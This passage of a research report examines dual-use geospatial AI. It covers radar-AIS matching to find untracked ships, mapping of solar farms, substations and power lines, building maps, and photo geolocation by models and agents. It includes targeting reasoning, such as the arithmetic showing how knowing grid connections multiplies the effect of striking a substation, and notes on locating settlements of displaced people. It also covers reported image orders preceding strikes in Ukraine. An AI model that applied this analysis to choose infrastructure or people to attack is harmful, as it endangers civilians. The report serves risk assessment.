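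For a fixed site, v is zero and the circle never grows, so a year-old image of a fuel depot still gives its position. A 24-hour delay, whether from slow processing or a company deliberately holding images back, can protect a warship at sea but not a refinery. At a fixed site, the delay at most postpones news of recent changes, such as damage or newly arrived aircraft. Mobile equipment that stops for a while falls in between. If a launcher stays put for six hours and images take two hours to arrive, an attacker has at most four hours to act.

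### Matching radar detections to ships' signals

Most large merchant ships carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position, mainly to prevent collisions. Linking a ship's positions over time is easy while it broadcasts honestly, because each position comes with the ship's identity. To find ships that do not broadcast, researchers detect every ship they can by radar and then remove those that match an AIS signal.

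Paolo and colleagues, many of them at the non-profit Global Fishing Watch, did this for the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021, using 2 petabytes of free Sentinel images and 53 billion AIS messages. The first step needed no AI. Software marked a radar pixel as a possible ship if

brightness > μ + n · σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding sea, and n was between 14 and 24 depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then rejected false detections and estimated each vessel's length. The system detected more than 95% of vessels over 50 m long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 m, but far fewer of the smaller ones.

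A ship's signals rarely coincide with the moment of the image, so the team had to estimate where each broadcasting ship was at that moment. They used a year of AIS data to map where ships of a given class and speed tend to be some minutes before or after a signal. They then scored each possible pairing of a ship with a detection:

score = p · L_detect · L_match.

Here p is the probability that the ship was at that spot, L_detect is the probability that the radar would detect it, and L_match reflects how well its known length agrees with its length in the image. The software accepted the highest-scoring pairs first, down to a cut-off score that the team set so that the total came to 17 million matches, the number they expected from the AIS data. This makes the global totals credible, but any single match could be wrong.

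"Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea" reports that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems, as was 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity. Classifying vessels as fishing or non-fishing is less certain than detecting them, because radar images at 20 m resolution cannot show which ones are fishing boats. A neural network inferred this from each vessel's length and surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port, and was right about 90% of the time.

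The study counts untracked ships but does not follow them over time. The two radar satellites passed over a typical stretch of coast about every six days, long enough for a ship at 20 knots to travel more than 5,000 km. Fixed structures were much easier to follow. The team took the median brightness of each pixel over six months of images, which removed the ships and left the oil platforms and wind turbines.

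Warships are exempt from the international rule on carrying AIS, so many would be among the unmatched detections. At any given moment, these would also include about 30,000 other vessels. Size would rule out many of the other vessels, since most fishing vessels are under 50 m long, although the network's length estimates had a typical error of 22 m. The study did not try to identify warships, and a single radar detection would rarely be enough to identify one.

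### What a missing signal means

A ship may be missing from AIS for innocent reasons. *DarkVesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) lists poor reception, faulty equipment and bad weather, and some vessels have no legal duty to broadcast. Paolo and colleagues say most untracked transport and energy vessels in Asia were in areas where satellites receive AIS poorly. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), the source of their matching method, found no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati.

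The length of a gap in a ship's broadcasts can still be informative. Suppose a ship stops broadcasting and reappears 24 hours later, 240 nautical miles away. At its usual 15 knots, the direct trip takes 16 hours, which leaves eight hours unexplained. It may have met another ship to transfer cargo, or its engine may have failed. If the trip would have required 40 knots, at least one of the broadcast positions is probably false.

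Sharma's design combines such checks with radar and optical images. It can process the images with any of several geospatial foundation models, including Prithvi. So far, Sharma has tested only whether the software components work, not how many dark ships the system finds. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) takes a narrower approach, estimating a ship's class and tonnage from radar so that software can check them against AIS records.

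### Recognising the same ship again

Without a signal from the object, a tracker has to rely on position and appearance. Picking out the same object in different images is called re-identification. Wang and colleagues built a public test of it with 1,832 optical and radar images of ships, at 0.75 m and 1 m resolution. The model receives one image of a ship and ranks other images by how close their embeddings are to that image's embedding. Matching across the two sensors is especially useful because a tracker who can use both kinds of satellite has shorter gaps between images.

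Matching a ship across two kinds of sensor is also especially difficult. In *SDF-Net*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that a hull keeps its shape and proportions from one sensor to the other while its surface texture looks completely different, so they train their network to rely on shape. In *Beyond Weight Adaptation*, Xian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept DINOv3 frozen and trained a small add-on of about 7 million parameters that adjusts its internal features. *Dual-Space Modality Consistency Learning for Universal Cross-Modal Re-Identification* (2026) trains networks to give the same ship similar embeddings in both kinds of image. The table shows how often several models ranked the right ship first.

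| Model | Optical to radar | Radar to optical | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, frozen | 6.2% | 1.5% | Xian and colleagues |
| Network built for the task | 33.8% | 29.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| DINOv3 with trained add-on | 43.1% | 34.3% | Xian and colleagues |
| Network trained to align embeddings | 41.5% | 47.8% | *Dual-Space Modality Consistency Learning for Universal Cross-Modal Re-Identification* |

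A small amount of training made DINOv3 competitive, although a test of the frozen model alone would have suggested that it was useless for this purpose. Small differences between scores mean little, because the scores move in steps of about 1.5 percentage points. This implies only about 65 searches in each direction, so the gap between 43.1% and 41.5% is a single ship. Most of the ships were at anchor, because Wang and colleagues found moving ones hard to photograph twice.

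Even the best of these models would soon lose a ship if it relied on appearance alone, though it could still be useful when the gaps between detections are short. An hour after the last detection, about five other ships are within the distance the ship could have travelled, and a mediocre matcher could often pick the right one, but after a day the number of other ships grows to about 3,000.

### Tracing the 2023 balloon backwards

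In early 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across North America until a US fighter jet shot it down on 4 February. Geospatial World's *AI Startup Uses Satellite Imagery to Retrace Path of Chinese Balloon* describes how the AI company Synthetaic found it a week later in Planet's archive of satellite images. Synthetaic's search tool works from a single example, similar to Pixxel's one-click search. Measurements from the image gave a diameter of 148 feet (45 m) and an altitude of 58,000 feet (nearly 18 km). Synthetaic then used this image as the example for searching older ones, and a model of air currents helped narrow the search area.

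Synthetaic traced the balloon with The New York Times. According to a summary by the Wisconsin Technology Council, they followed it back to within hours of its launch in China and found that someone had steered it remotely at times. Quartz places the launch site on Hainan island.

The Chinese spy balloon was much easier to follow than a ship because winds limited where it could go, it floated above nearly all clouds, and few other objects looked like it. Overview's *Chinese Spy Balloon* shows it as several blobs of different colours because the colour bands were captured at slightly different times. Planet had also already photographed the route. Its satellites, about 200 of them, cover over 300 million km² a day, according to Taiwan News.

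The balloon was already gone, so latency did not matter. The search came too late to help anyone intercept it, but traced it back to a launch site that was still there. Tracking a moving object backwards in time can therefore reveal a fixed target, and the archive used for such searches keeps growing.

### Running models aboard satellites

Tracking a moving target requires recent results. Satellites usually send whole images to the ground for analysis, which can take hours or days. A satellite that runs a detector on board can send only the ships' positions. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cuts the delay from hours to minutes. If the delay fell from six hours to ten minutes, the area to search for a moving ship would shrink by a factor of about 1,300.

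Their system, which ran on the CogniSAT-6 satellite, also compares ships between two passes, usually two or three days apart. It gives each possible pair a cost:

cost = distance / 20 km + length difference / 30% + width difference / 30%.

The software chooses the set of pairs that match best overall, using no ship twice. It discards pairs that do not fit the overall shift between the two images, then any whose ships are more than 1 km apart or differ in size by more than 20%. The remaining pairs are ships that have hardly moved. The satellite reports the other ships as changes but does not determine where the departed ones went.

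Precision and recall were above 80% in nearly all of the ten image pairs, three of which the satellite processed in orbit. However, a match counted as correct even if it joined two different ships of similar size at the same anchorage. When Castro Traba and colleagues counted a match as correct only if AIS confirmed it was the same ship, precision fell to as little as one third.

In *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Prithvi on the International Space Station. They shrank the model from 1.2 GB to 73 MB by training a small network to reproduce the large one's outputs. The station's camera had failed, so they tested the model on cloud and flood detection using uploaded images. An operator can give such a model a new task by sending up only a small output layer. The operator of a flood-mapping satellite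 could therefore switch it to detecting ships, if its images were sharp enough.

Faster processing does not reduce the time between images. Castro Traba and colleagues acknowledge that a single satellite cannot revisit a place often enough for continuous tracking, and they propose constellations in which a detection by one satellite determines where the next one looks.

### Fishing, sanctions and rescue

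The same methods have considerable civilian value. The radar study revealed fishing that no public map had shown, including more than five untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve. Its lead co-author, David Kroodsma, told Duke's Nicholas School that such monitoring was once available only to those who could pay and is now free to all nations. Sanctions officials can use it to look for tankers that stop broadcasting their positions while loading oil or transferring it to another ship.

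In search and rescue, a disabled boat drifting at 2 knots is within 89 km of its last known position after a day, so the area to search is one hundredth of that for a ship travelling at 20 knots. But many boats in distress are small and made of wood or fibreglass, and radar often misses them.

Clouds remain a serious limit for optical satellites. In one pair of images from Port Said, they hid most of the ships, and the system on CogniSAT-6 matched only 9 of the 30 ships that had stayed, according to AIS. Radar works through cloud, but there are fewer radar satellites, and sharper radar images cover less area. Ordering images is also expensive. Wang and colleagues concentrated on ports and canals to capture as many ships as possible in each image, and their whole dataset comes from 43 images. A state that can afford its own constellation might follow a ship for days. An armed group that relied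 on free images would learn where ships usually gather but would soon lose track of any ship that stopped broadcasting.

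## Mapping infrastructure and settlements

Power stations, substations and villages stay where they are, so a map of them remains useful for years. Energy planners and aid groups need such maps to bring electricity to people who lack it, and an attacker could use the same maps to choose targets. Models have become fairly good at finding sites visible from above, but they are much worse at working out how those sites connect or what a building is for.

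### From pixels to a list of sites

Most infrastructure mapping uses segmentation. A model gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a solar farm, for example, and software joins neighbouring high-scoring pixels into a shape and traces its outline. Simple arithmetic can then add details that the image does not show. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Global Renewables Watch*, estimated the capacity of each solar farm from its area:

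capacity = area × power density

For farms built before 2019, they assumed 51.5 MW per km², so a farm of 2 km² comes out at 103 MW.

The team mapped solar farms and onshore wind turbines worldwide in Planet's satellite images at 4.7 m resolution. Their training labels came from OpenStreetMap, where many outlines were misplaced or out of date. They trained a model, removed the labels that its predictions did not roughly match, and trained it again with its false detections added as negative examples. For turbines, precision rose from 60% to 91% and recall from 71% to 82%.

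The final model found 80% of the solar pixels in the test set but matched only 20% of the individual installations. It presumably merged neighbouring installations or split single ones, which affects site counts much more than pixel counts. National capacity estimates still correlated closely with official figures (r² of 0.96).

The finished map has 86,410 solar installations and 375,197 turbines. Running both models over the whole world took 658 GPU hours and cost between $281 and $2,014. A global solar inventory published in 2021 took 20,000 GPU hours. Neither model was a geospatial foundation model, so anyone with access to the images could already do this kind of mapping cheaply without one.

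Mapping smaller objects requires sharper images. *OpenPVMapper* (2026) maps rooftop solar panels across mainland France from aerial photographs with a resolution of 0.2 m. One network identifies image tiles that contain panels, with an F1 of 84%, and another outlines the panels. The map includes homes and small businesses that public registries leave out, so it provides information about individual households as well as an energy system.

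### What foundation models add

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven foundation models on infrastructure around the world. Each model received free Sentinel images at 10 m resolution, covering 600 m by 600 m with a facility at the centre, and had to classify the facility as one of ten types.

| Type of facility | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Airport | 85% |
| Train station | 82% |
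| Data centre | 78% |
| Transmission substation | 39% |
| Distribution substation | 33% |

The web version of DINOv3 performed best overall, with an average F1 of 58%, compared with 39% for a small network trained from scratch. It still reached 53% with only 30% of the labels. Its much larger size may explain some of its advantage.

These gains depended on fine-tuning. When Guthrie and colleagues froze the models and trained only a simple classifier on top, none of the seven beat the small network. AlphaEarth's users cannot fine-tune it because they have only its embeddings.

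The test measures how well a model can name a facility, which is easier than finding one. As in the RRS-10K test of military scenes, no image showed empty land, so the scores don't measure false alarms there. The substation scores may be too low because the labels came from OpenStreetMap. When the team checked substations in Maine and New Hampshire by hand, only 42% clearly belonged to one of the two types. Still, the two types look nearly identical at 10 m, which a better model would not change.

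On some tasks, foundation models perform barely better than conventional networks. *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals* (Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten foundation models with conventional networks on 16 tasks. On the task for the peace goal, detecting damage from conflict, the best foundation model scored 98.6% and a conventional network trained from scratch scored 98.2%.

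Other studies map substations in more detail. *Improving satellite imagery segmentation using multiple Sentinel-2 revisits* (2024) outlines them at 10 m resolution, using four or five images of most places. *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping* (2025) counts the equipment inside them at about 0.6 m resolution, but starts from a file of known substation locations. Such detail has good civilian uses. *A Reproducible Method for Mapping Electricity Transmission Infrastructure* (2024) labels 52,273 components at 1,313 American substations to help estimate the damage a solar storm could do to the grid.

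### Joining the parts into a network

A list of pylons and substations becomes a grid only when someone adds the connections. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *GridTracer*, did this with images at 0.3 m. One network detects towers and poles, often by their shadows. Another gives each pixel a probability of showing a power line. For each pair of nearby towers i and j, the software averages those probabilities along the straight strip between them:

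S(i, j) = (1/n) · Σ (line probability of each pixel in the strip)

where n is the number of pixels in the strip. If the average is high enough, the software draws a connection.

GridTracer's F1 for towers and connections together was 63%, while people working from the same kind of images reached 77%. Power lines may be only a pixel wide, and they disappear against pale ground. Errors also build up along a line. If a detector finds each tower with a probability of 90%, it finds all ten towers of a line only 35% of the time, and one missing tower cuts the mapped line in two. People fill in such gaps because they know that power lines do not stop in the middle of a field.

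In *Predictive mapping of the global power system using open data*, Arderne, Zorn and colleagues (2020) inferred where medium-voltage lines run without observing the lines themselves. They merged a year of night-time satellite images at 450 m resolution and picked out places brighter than their surroundings, which probably had electricity. An algorithm then joined those places to the known grid by the route with the lowest total weight. A map cell with an existing line had a weight of 0, a cell with a motorway 0.10 and a cell without a road 1. The predicted lines therefore mostly follow roads, as real ones often do.

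Arderne and colleagues checked the map against real networks in 14 countries. It correctly showed whether a 15 km wide square contained a line 75% of the time, though marking every square "no line" would have scored 58%. It found 60% of the squares that had a line. ESMAP's *Derived map of global electricity transmission and distribution lines*, a World Bank copy of the results, gives the accuracy as about 70% at 1 km. That is good enough for budgeting a national electrification programme, but not for locating a particular pylon.

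| Target | Image resolution | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-voltage lines, inferred | 450 m, plus road maps | 75% of 15 km squares correct | Arderne and colleagues |
| Type of facility | 10 m | F1 of 28–85%, depending on type | Guthrie and colleagues |
| Wind turbines | 4.7 m | 91% precision, 82% recall | Robinson and colleagues |
| Power towers and their connections | 0.3 m | F1 of 63% | Huang and colleagues |
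| Rooftop solar panels | 0.2 m | F1 of 84% for finding tiles with panels | *OpenPVMapper* |

### Why the connections matter more than the list

Suppose a region has 19 substations that look alike from above. One main substation feeds three regional ones, and each of those feeds five local ones. Each local substation serves 10,000 people.

| Substation | Number | People who lose power if one fails |
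|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 150,000 |
| Regional | 3 | 50,000 |
| Local | 15 | 10,000 |

An attacker with a complete list but no knowledge of the connections can only pick at random. The expected effect of disabling one substation is

(150,000 + 3 × 50,000 + 15 × 10,000) / 19 ≈ 24,000 people.

An attacker who knows only about the main substation can cut off 150,000, more than six times as many. With only the list, an attacker would have to disable ten substations for a better-than-even chance of hitting the main one.

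If the network also had a back-up supply that could feed all three regional substations, losing the main substation would cut off nobody, although every building in the original network would look the same. The map by Arderne and colleagues would miss the back-up supply because their algorithm joins each place to the grid by a single route. They warn that the map does not reproduce real network configurations and is unsuited to detailed electrical modelling.

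Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system are a real example of striking the connections between facilities. RUSI's *Zelenskyy says Russia using Chinese satellites to photograph nuclear plants* (2024) quotes two of the British think tank's researchers, Jack Watling and Darya Dolzikova, on Russia's extensive strikes against the substations that link nuclear plants to the rest of the grid. According to DW, a plant that loses its substation cannot deliver electricity, and the reactor must switch to emergency mode. An attacker can work this out from engineering knowledge, without a satellite model.

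Information about connections between facilities mostly comes from records. *A Multimodal Dataset for Large Language Model Applications in the Energy Domain* (2026) packages public data on European substations, power plants and high-voltage links as ready-made tables of nodes and connections. A model that analyzes images would add little for someone who already has such tables, and would be more useful in countries without good records, which are often where planners need it most.

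A building's function is similarly hard to see. The vision-language models in the RRS-10K test were much better at naming the type of a military site than at inferring what a facility was used for. Guthrie and colleagues dropped waterworks from their results because the designs vary too much between regions to look consistent at 10 m resolution. A large plain roof may cover a warehouse, a factory or a shelter, and telling which usually requires a street photograph, a business register or someone who has been inside.

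### Buildings and the people in them

The largest public maps of this kind show ordinary buildings. Google's Open Buildings dataset has about 1.8 billion building outlines across Africa, Latin America and much of southern Asia. A segmentation model drew them from images with a resolution of about 0.5 m. Microsoft publishes a similar dataset with more than a billion outlines. Google has also estimated yearly changes in buildings from free Sentinel-2 images with a resolution of 10 m. Open Buildings includes an area and a confidence score for each outline, but no information about the building's use or occupants.

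Humanitarian groups rely on such maps to estimate how many people live in a place and to plan vaccinations or food deliveries. The places they serve are often missing from official maps. *PGRID* (2024) describes a method for mapping power poles and lines in settlements in Kenya's Turkana region, using drone images at 6 cm resolution and labels from volunteer humanitarian mappers. Omissions from a map can also cause harm. Arderne and colleagues found that their method misses connected villages that give off too little light, so a planner who trusted the map could wrongly conclude that the grid had never reached them.

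The same data can help someone who wants to remove or attack the residents. A city government could use yearly building maps to spot new homes in an informal settlement and demolish them before the settlement grows. An armed group could look for clusters of new shelters to locate displaced people. The locations of large camps are usually public, so the added danger is greatest for small groups that have avoided attention. Delaying the images' release by a few months would do little to protect these groups if they could not move again.

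Building outlines are dangerous to a minority village mainly when combined with other data, because they show houses but not the religion or ethnicity of the people inside. A government with a census or residents' register that records these details could use a building map to help locate isolated homes. An armed group is less likely to have such records. Rao, Mai and Gao (2023), in *Building Privacy-Preserving and Secure Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, warn that a vision-language model could itself learn to connect a picture of a building with residents who had mentioned it on social media. They present this as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens.

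Publishing building counts per square kilometre instead of building outlines would hide isolated homes less well than homes in a town, since a count of one still reveals that somebody lives there. Counts would also be of little use to a vaccination team that has to visit every house, so aid groups may need the detailed map even where publishing it would be reckless.

### The Strava heat map

In November 2017, the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' exercise, built from about a billion recorded activities. The following January, an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that the map showed the outlines of military bases. In parts of Syria and Afghanistan, few local people used the app, so the running routes of foreign soldiers stood out clearly. Strava had left out names, but this did not hide a group that made up nearly all the users in an area.

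The evidence that the heat map exposed bases is strong, because anyone could compare its bright loops with satellite images, but the evidence that this caused harm is much weaker. Many of the bases were already known, and their exposure does not show that anyone used the map to plan an attack. Satellite images show walls and roofs, and the map mainly added that people were living there and where they regularly ran. In August 2018, the US Department of Defense banned personnel from using location-tracking features in operational areas.

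### Image orders before strikes on Ukraine

In March 2024, The Atlantic reported that unknown customers had ordered commercial satellite images of places in Ukraine shortly before Russian missiles hit them. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian insider suggests Russia's precision strikes rely on US satellite imagery* (2024), American companies received at least nine requests for images of an airfield near Myrhorod in the week before a strike in April 2022. Kyiv Post reports that an imagery specialist had found more than 350 such cases in the first year of the war.

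The Ukrainian investigative agency Molfar (2024) then examined 321 missile strikes from 2022 and found earlier image orders for 277 of them, or 86%. This sounds conclusive, but its meaning depends on how often customers ordered images of places that Russia did not strike:

strength of evidence = share of struck places with earlier orders / share of similar unstruck places with orders

If customers had ordered images of 10% of similar places in a typical week, the ratio would be 8.6, which would be strong evidence of a connection. At 80%, it would be about 1.1, which would be almost no evidence. Journalists, governments and aid groups all had reasons to buy images of Ukraine in 2022, so the share could have been high. Molfar describes no comparison with similar places. It quotes a specialist in geospatial intelligence who found the pattern consistent with Ukrainian suspicions but said that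 the data could not prove a causal link.

The evidence about power plants is thinner still. Molfar's clearest example is nine images of the Zaporizhzhia hydroelectric plant taken in the two weeks before a strike in March 2024, long after the period its sample covers. Ukrinform's *Chinese satellite imaging of Ukraine links with Russian strikes on energy facilities* reports a similar allegation by President Volodymyr Zelensky, who spoke of correlations. In September 2024, Zelensky said Russia was using Chinese satellites to photograph nuclear plants, but the Kyiv Independent notes that he did not say whether the satellites were commercial.

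Molfar's test of resellers is more persuasive, though narrower. It suggests that a buyer with a false identity could get around satellite companies' sales policies. Maxar says it has ended all business with Russian organisations, and Planet says it sells to responsible customers such as governments and news media. Molfar's staff posed as customers from Kazakhstan and asked resellers for images of Congo, since asking for Ukraine would have raised suspicion. One reseller agreed to supply Maxar images, and another offered archived images from WorldView-2, a high-resolution commercial satellite. The test does not show that Russia got around the policies before any particular strike.

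Power station locations are publicly known, so an attacker would not need a new image to find one. But a recent image could show whether earlier damage had put a station out of action or how far repairs had progressed. A trained analyst can judge this by eye for one plant. A model would save more time for an attacker tracking repairs at hundreds of substations, provided the images were sharp enough to show the damaged equipment.

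## Models that locate photographs and combine sources

A photograph taken at a building's gate often shows what the building is for, which a satellite image rarely does. To use that photograph for mapping, someone has to know where the photographer stood. Phones can store coordinates with each picture, but people and websites often remove them. Working out the location from the scene instead is called geolocation. Investigators use it to check whether a video of an air raid comes from the town named in its caption. It can also help a stalker find a victim's street, or an army find the base in a soldier's selfie.

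### Cells, similar pictures and clues

One approach treats the task as a multiple-choice question. Developers divide the Earth into cells, and a network trained on photographs with known coordinates gives each cell a probability. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, describe a well-known example from Stanford University. They based their cells on administrative boundaries, because road markings and street signs often change at a border. Ordinary training would treat a guess in the next cell as no better than one on another continent, so they gave partial credit for near misses:

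credit for cell i = exp(−(dᵢ − d₀) / 75)

Here dᵢ is the distance in kilometres from the photograph's true location to the centre of cell i, and d₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away than the correct cell's gets a value of 0.37, and one 750 km farther away gets a value close to zero.

Retrieval software turns the photograph into an embedding, finds the most similar picture in a database and uses that picture's location as its guess. PIGEON combines the two methods, first choosing likely cells and then comparing the photograph with known places inside them. The second step raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3% to 4.8%.

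Vision-language models can locate a photograph from visual clues, as people do in GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is. Georgia Tech describes how the world champion, Radu Casapu, located one rural scene. He thought a white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia from trees resembling eucalyptus, and chose Spain because of the wide, flat signposts. Georgia Tech researchers built a test with Casapu and other top players, and found that models located scenes almost as well as the players but struggled to explain their reasoning. A reviewer should therefore check the proposed place itself, since a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the guess is right.

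### Measuring the error

Researchers usually report the share of guesses that fall within each of five distances of the true location: 1 km (street level), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). The term "street level" overstates the precision of the 1 km threshold, because a circle with that radius covers about 3 km², which in a dense city can hold tens of thousands of people. A circle with a 25 km radius covers 625 times that area.

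The median error is the distance from the true location within which half of a model's guesses fall. It can be far below the mean error, because a few guesses on the wrong continent pull the mean up. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured a median error of 9 km and a mean of 521 km for one model on a single set of photographs.

Some papers also use a score modelled on GeoGuessr's, where d is the error in kilometres:

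score = 5,000 · exp(−d / 1,492.7)

An error of 1 km scores 4,997 and an error of 25 km scores 4,917. That difference is trivial in a game, but the smaller error reveals someone's neighbourhood and the larger one only their city, so the score is a poor measure of the danger to any one person.

### PIGEON and its developers' warning

Haas and colleagues trained PIGEON on 400,000 images from 100,000 GeoGuessr locations. On 5,000 new locations, its median error was 44 km. It placed 5.4% of them within 1 km and 40.4% within 25 km, and identified the right country for 92%. It ranked among the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players and won all six games against one of the world's best professionals.

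PIGEON received four images covering the full circle around each spot, an advantage that most people who find a photograph online do not have. A sister model, PIGEOTTO, takes a single ordinary photograph and had a median error of 383 km on YFCC4k, a public test of 4,536 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

As far as Haas and colleagues knew, theirs was the first leading paper on the subject in five years to be written without military funding. They wrote that any attempt to develop the technology for military use "should come under particular scrutiny". They published their code but withheld the trained models, although they noted that no such system could yet reliably find the right street.

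### What models could do in 2026

General-purpose models have since outperformed PIGEOTTO without special training for the task. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the YFCC4k photographs to two hosted models from Google and OpenAI, with a short prompt and no search tools. Shi and colleagues tested two older models on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs, after removing famous landmarks and explicit location labels.

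| Model | Photographs | Web search | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGEOTTO (2023) | YFCC4k | no | 10.4% | 23.7% | Haas and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | YFCC4k | no | 17.2% | 29.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | YFCC4k | no | 24.3% | 41.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 525 ordinary scenes | no | 7.6% | 39.2% | Shi and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 525 ordinary scenes | yes | 11.0% | 37.5% | Shi and colleagues |
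| GPT-5-mini, structured procedure | 525 ordinary scenes | yes | 17.0% | 48.4% | Shi and colleagues |
| Gemini-3-Flash, structured procedure | 525 ordinary scenes | yes | 25.7% | 58.5% | Shi and colleagues |

The progress since PIGEOTTO is probably larger than the table suggests. About 75% of the YFCC4k pictures come from people who also have pictures in the collection that most specialised systems train on or search, so a system can score well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits. Jiang and colleagues removed those photographers' pictures from the database of GeoRanker, the best specialised system on this test. GeoRanker then placed 12% of the test pictures within 1 km of the correct location, compared with 25% when they removed the same number of pictures at random. PIGEOTTO was trained on essentially the same collection, so its score is probably too high as well.

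Recognising the photographer is a flaw in the test, but it also endangers that person's privacy. When a retrieval system's best match came from the same photographer, that match was within 1 km of the right place 78% of the time. After Jiang and colleagues excluded the photographer's other pictures, the figure fell to 5%. People who have posted many pictures with coordinates therefore make their later ones easier to locate.

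Hosted models' scores can also be too high. On a second test, made of roadside images, Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 7% within 1 km of where they were taken. But 274 of the 5,000 images had their coordinates legibly printed on them. If the model read the coordinates on all 274, it placed about 1.6% of the other images within 1 km.

In the tests by Shi and colleagues, web search alone helped GPT-5-mini with precise locations but not with finding the right city. The larger gain came from a structured procedure in which the model lists clues before guessing, then narrows its answer in stages. The procedure cost less than 20 cents per photograph. Signs were the most common clue in Gemini-3-Flash's explanations of its precise successes, appearing in 69% of them. Vegetation and climate dominated when it found only the region. None of the four hosted models in the table was its company's strongest at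 the time, so these figures are better read as a lower limit.

How models compare with skilled people is less clear. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested a claim by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that its models were approaching "superhuman" ability with outdoor photographs. They found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that in Bellingcat's tests of June 2025, the search tool Google Lens still beat most language models.

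Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation* plots the models' median error on 6,000 photographs beside that of human GeoGuessr players, using data from the PIGEON study. The comparison is weakened because the players were looking at street scenes in a game, not at the photographs the models received. A fair comparison would give both the same pictures and tools.

### What an agent adds

Image search and the web are the most useful tools for an agent (a language model that calls other software) when it locates photographs. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that judges how difficult a picture is and chooses its tools accordingly. The agent beat OpenAI's o3 model by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and outside clues cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. *Learning to Wander* (2026) reports that observing a scene step by step reduced o3's distance error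 by 139 km.

An agent that works with maps and satellite images turns a plain-language request, such as one to rank neighbourhoods by hurricane damage, into calls to image archives, detectors and map databases. The quality of those maps and images limits the quality of its answer.

Cazares presents this kind of agent as a vision of where the field is heading, and there is still little published evidence that such agents work reliably. Google has built one as part of Earth AI, which also includes the detector that learns from a user's corrections. The agent is built on the Gemini language model and calls separate models for imagery, population and the environment. Google has tested it on a set of crisis scenarios. A good result on those scenarios is evidence that the parts work together, but it does not show how often the agent would be right in an unfamiliar region with poor maps.

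Nvidia's GeoNeMo is at an earlier stage. *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* (Casterline, 2026) announced it on 1 December as an open toolkit for building geospatial models and agents on the ground and aboard satellites. It includes ready-made agent skills, fast software for processing map and radar data, and tools for tuning models. The announcement contains no accuracy figures. The satellite company Planet, the defence contractor Leidos and the research organisation MITRE are "exploring" its use, which shows interest but not a working system. GeoNeMo could still make misuse easier, because packaging these parts together reduces the engineering work for every user, including hostile ones.

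### Small errors in a long chain

Agents depend on models that still misread simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average for these five fell to 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

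Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses in visual tasks that people find easy. Someone using a satellite image wants positions and counts, and models were also weak at both in the RRS-10K test of military scenes.

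Errors compound across steps, as they do for a ship's track. If each step is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 10 steps is right 74% of the time and one of 20 steps 54%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Kelly and colleagues did not test agents and kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Many routine steps should be easier than those questions, but small objects seen from above may be harder than mugs.

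Repeating a step and taking a majority vote has limited benefit. Roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which a vote cannot fix. Adding a second model may not help either, because 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial question. More reasoning time does little for vision. It raised the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by only 3 percentage points on visual questions, compared with 42 on mathematical and symbolic ones.

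The effect of an error also depends on where in the chain it occurs. If an agent counts lorries in 500 car parks and is sometimes one too high or too low, many of the errors cancel in the total. An error at the start, however, carries through to every later step. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes how the chatbot Grok misidentified a photograph of floods in Spain as Venice, and notes that models often built later conclusions on an early mistake. *REVERSE* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents, which cropped the wrong part of a picture, searched for it and then followed the misleading results.

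Checking intermediate results can rescue a long chain. If a check catches and corrects a share c of the errors in each step, the chance that the step ends up right rises from p to

p + (1 − p) · c

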